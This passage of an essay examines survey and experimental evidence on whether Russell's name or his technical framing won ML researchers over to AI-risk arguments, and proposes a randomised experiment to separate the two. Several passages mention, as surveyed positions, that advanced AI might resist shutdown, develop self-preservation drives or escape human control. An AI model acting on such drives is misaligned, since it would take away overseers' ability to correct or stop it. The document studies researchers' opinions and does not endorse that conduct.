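He also gives a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great harm. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory can make at most 10 + *y* units, where *y* is the pollution it causes and can be anything from 0 to 100. If the objective depends only on output, *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The best plan is then to make 110 units and set pollution to 100, because each unit of pollution allows another unit of output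 and carries no penalty.

AI Impacts repeated the question twice. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 replies from about 4,271 authors contacted, or 17 percent. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it wrote to authors from five conferences and a journal, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies, or 15 percent. Each person saw only some of the questions.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
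|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | about 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | about two thirds | 82% | 86% |
| It is at least as valuable to work on today as other AI problems | about a third | 60% | 70% |
| The intelligence-explosion argument has at least about even odds of being right | 51% | 54% | 53% |
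| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The rise from 39 to 58 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 100 people had answered the question in each year, chance would typically shift the difference by about 7 points, well below the observed 19. But people who agreed that the problem was important did not always want to work on it. In 2022, 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, and 40 percent thought it less valuable to work on.

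### The argument from "some people"

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, but credited the argument only to "some people". The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. This resembles Bostrom's premise about a fast takeoff. Agreement changed by only three points between 2016 and 2022. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 232 answers in 2016 and 386 in 2022, so chance alone could easily produce that difference.

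The AI Impacts surveys can't establish whether Russell's standing won support for his argument. Support rose for the argument attributed to him but not for the anonymous one about an intelligence explosion, which is consistent with his standing having mattered. However, the first argument is about goals and the second is about speed, and the questions about them also differed. AI Impacts asked whether Russell's argument pointed at an important problem and whether the explosion argument was correct, and people can think a problem is important while doubting much of the argument for it. Russell's name was also in the question every year, so it can't explain the rise unless researchers had come to respect him more, which the surveys did not measure.

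The answers about safety research are the best reason to doubt that Russell's name caused the rise in support for his argument. The question about safety research didn't include anyone's name, yet support for giving it more priority rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, about as much as support for Russell's argument. Researchers seem to have become more concerned about safety in general without becoming more convinced of an intelligence explosion.

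Surveyed researchers distinguished Russell's argument from popular fears. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2022, 59 percent of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Russell's name may have helped his argument avoid that suspicion, but its technical language may also have helped.

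### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the rise since 2016. Earlier systems such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 might have. But researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything had moved only from 2061 to 2060. If researchers had become more worried because such machines seemed closer, their forecasts should have moved more.

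It did move the following year, by 13 years, but the share who called Russell's problem very important or more fell from 58 to 54 percent. That drop could be chance, even if all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered the question. The average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, also fell, from 14 percent to its 2016 level of 9 percent. This is some evidence against the explanation that opinion moved mainly because AI systems improved.

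Progress in AI may have made the problem seem more urgent without making it seem more important. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of survey respondents who thought working on it today was at least as valuable as working on other problems rose from 60 to 70 percent. Similarly, Bengio accepted much of Russell's argument in 2019 but did not change his own work until after ChatGPT.

The timing fits the explanations based on standing and framing, but cannot separate them. *Human Compatible* came out between the first two surveys, as did much of the technical research that followed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many people also joined the field in those years, and if they were more worried than existing members, the average level of concern would have risen without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts recontacted people from earlier surveys in 2022 to check for this, but its summary of the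 survey doesn't report the results of that comparison.

Newer evidence does not yet settle the matter. In a July 2025 reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace*, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and no matching survey from before ChatGPT exists for comparison.

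### Who replied and who asked

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the surveys would overstate concern. Comparisons between years would still be fair as long as the same kinds of people replied each time. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person invited. But estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority.

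How much respondents had thought about the subject made more difference. Of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71 percent gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought about them only a little. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may think about it more. Only about one respondent in ten had thought about the subject a great deal, so the results did not come from a large number of committed believers.

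A messenger can also affect who replies. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the letter they sent to the hundred most cited AI researchers for their 2012–2013 survey. Bostrom signed the letter, which mentioned his forthcoming book and urged people to answer even if they found the exercise "futile or misguided". Some of the 71 who did not reply may have been avoiding Bostrom, or they may have been busy. In its survey invitations, AI Impacts described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions would be less likely to affect whether they replied.

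### Randomised wording

The AI Impacts surveys include some experiments on framing, in which respondents were randomly given different versions of a question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take for human-level machines to have a 50 percent chance of existing. They asked others how likely such machines were to exist by certain dates. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Wording evidently affects ML researchers' forecasts despite their expertise.

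In another experiment, one group of researchers gave an average chance of 16.2 percent that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A different group gave 19.4 percent to the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. If researchers judged consistently, the second figure would not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise, or that a specific story seems more likely because it is more typical of what people have in mind. Noise is a less convincing explanation of the 2023 result, because the gap of 3.2 points is more than two and a half times its standard error.

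People do not always find a less specific claim more probable, and Bostrom's detailed scenarios might have made the danger easier to believe for some readers. So if researchers preferred Russell's case, the fact that he claimed less may not fully explain why.

When Grace and colleagues added a more familiar example, research on bias in AI models, to their list of examples of safety research, respondents gave safety research about the same priority as before. Russell may therefore have gained less than Alexander supposed by starting with present-day harms, though adding one example to a list is a much smaller change than rewriting a book.

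### The pilot by Gates and Burns

Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closer to testing the messengers themselves. In a 2022 pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading ML conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Each researcher rated every item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

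| Overall place | Author and year | Background | Section in which people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, 2022 | ML researcher at Berkeley | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, 2022 | Interviewer of ML researchers | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, 2022 | Researcher on language models | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, 2021 | Co-founder of OpenAI | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, 2014 | Textbook author | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, 2019 | Alignment researcher | 5 |
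| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, 2021 | Analyst at a grant-making organisation | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Philosopher | 3 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material to philosophical material, and that what they preferred tended to come from ML researchers. Participants asked for evidence and objected to speculation in their comments, much as Etzioni and others had after Bostrom's talk in Phoenix. But the ML researchers also wrote the more technical pieces, so the pilot cannot show whether participants were responding to the authors or to the texts.

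Standing does not explain all of the ranking. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, ranked above Schulman and Christiano, who had both done influential work in deep learning. Gates's talk was about ML researchers' opinions, which may have interested other ML researchers more than an argument would have. Participants also knew that Gates was running the study and may have been polite.

Russell's middle ranking is not good evidence that his name had little influence, because his piece was eight years old and most of the others were recent. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, so earlier pieces could have affected opinions of later ones. The sample was also small. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance would produce a gap at least that large about 29 percent of the time.

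Gates and Burns did not include anything by Bostrom. Carlsmith is the nearest substitute because he is a philosopher who argues that advanced AI may seek power. But he is much less famous, and researchers watched or read one of his talks, not a book.

### Liking and persuasion

Readers of the study objected that people may like an article because it makes few demanding claims. Steinhardt says little about extinction in his series, and one reader pointed out that an article that was not about AI risk could have ranked first. Cotra and Carlsmith argued more directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they ranked last.

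The objection is valid for the ratings, since nobody measured whether participants became more worried or changed their plans. But it does not explain why Gates came second with a talk entirely about alignment and existential risk. Someone who likes a mild introduction may also be more willing to read a stronger argument later.

Gates had better evidence of persuasion from interviews in February and March 2022 with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. These arguments are close to Russell's King Midas problem and his coffee robot, but Gates did not mention Russell or Bostrom in the questions.

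Interviewees were divided on both arguments. Many sceptics answered, as LeCun does, that designers would choose better objectives and that testing or oversight would catch mistakes. Five or six months later, 51 percent of respondents said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of it.

These results suggest that a long conversation can influence researchers without a famous author behind the argument, though a famous name might still have added something. There was no comparison group of researchers whom Gates had not interviewed. People may have exaggerated the effect out of kindness to the interviewer, or changed their views for other reasons in the meantime.

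### Field's randomised readings

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, avoided one weakness of the pilot by giving each participant a single reading at random. The survey had 111 participants, mostly academics, from about 1,090 invitations. They read one of four pieces:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- an essay by Bill Joy, a computer scientist, that deals mainly with other dangerous technologies
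- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which describes a dramatic near future
- an article from the magazine *Wired* that does not mention existential risk, as a control

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They rated Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the readings changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Field's finding matched the worry of the pilot's critics that people could approve of an argument without being persuaded by it.

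The test could have missed a modest change, however. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. Given how much answers to the statement about catastrophic risks varied, a simple comparison of two readings could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Adjusting for people's earlier beliefs would help, but the test could still miss small effects. Field also changed the text along with the author, so Russell's piece may have done best because it was the most relevant and least dramatic of the three warnings.

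Many participants knew little about the ideas the two books share. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, though 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Participants who knew the term were less likely to think that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But concern could also lead people to read about safety, and the sample included some professional safety researchers, who would naturally be both knowledgeable and worried.

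If Field is right, the usual comparison between Bostrom and Russell overlooks the simpler possibility that some researchers were unmoved by both because they never read either one.

### Crossing the names with the texts

None of these studies showed readers the same text under different authors' names. An experiment could do this with two short texts, both arguing that machines with badly specified objectives may escape human control. One would use an objective function and a Markov decision process, and the other would tell a story in Bostrom's style. Neither would mention a fast takeoff, so that both made the same claim. Each participant would read one randomly chosen text, attributed at random to Russell or Bostrom.

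The texts should be new, because many researchers would recognise the paperclip machine. Bostrom and Russell would also have to approve both texts, so that the experimenters could honestly say that either man endorsed what the participant was reading. The explanations then predict different results:

- If standing matters, both texts will do better under Russell's name.
- If framing matters, the technical text will do better under both names.
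- If technical language helps only a trusted author, the technical text will do better only under the name that readers trust more.
- If neither matters much, all four groups will respond about equally.

The last result alone would not show that progress changes minds, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test with new participants after a major advance in AI and see whether all four groups had become more concerned. They should also ask participants, weeks before the reading, whether they consider Russell and Bostrom members of their field. An effect of Russell's name would better support the insider explanation if it were strongest among participants who consider him a member.

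Liking would be the least important outcome. Participants could say how far they accept each step of the argument and estimate the chance of extinction, both before the reading and a month after it. The experimenters could also offer them a place at a safety workshop and check a year or two later whether they had published on the subject. They would need to invite people at random rather than rely on volunteers, who may already be more worried than their colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event began with an average estimate of 50.5 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment, three times the average among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts.

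The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For knowledgeable people who already had an opinion, Kumkale and colleagues put the immediate effect of a credible source at 0.24 standard deviations. On Field's question about catastrophic risks, that would be about 0.3 of a point. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the formula is:

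people under each name = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

With *d* = 0.24, this gives 273 people under each name, or 546 in all. That sample would also be large enough to detect a framing effect of the same size, because half the people under each name would read the technical text. Field lost about a fifth of participants before the last part of the survey, so about 700 people would have to start. At a response rate of 15 percent, that would require roughly 4,700 invitations.

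Testing whether technical language helps only a trusted author is harder, because it requires comparing the technical text's effect under one name with its effect under the other. Detecting a difference of 0.24 between those two effects would take four times as many people, with about 2,800 starting and 2,200 finishing. About 2,800 people took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for which it found 18,459 working email addresses. Using participants' answers from before the reading could cut the number needed by about half if those answers correlated at 0.7 with the later ones.

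A small change to the AI Impacts survey would provide a much cheaper test. Half the respondents could see Russell's argument under his name, as now, and the other half could see it credited to "some people". If the question received as many answers as it did in 2023 (1,322), the survey would probably detect a difference of 8 percentage points or more between the two groups in the share who called the problem very important.
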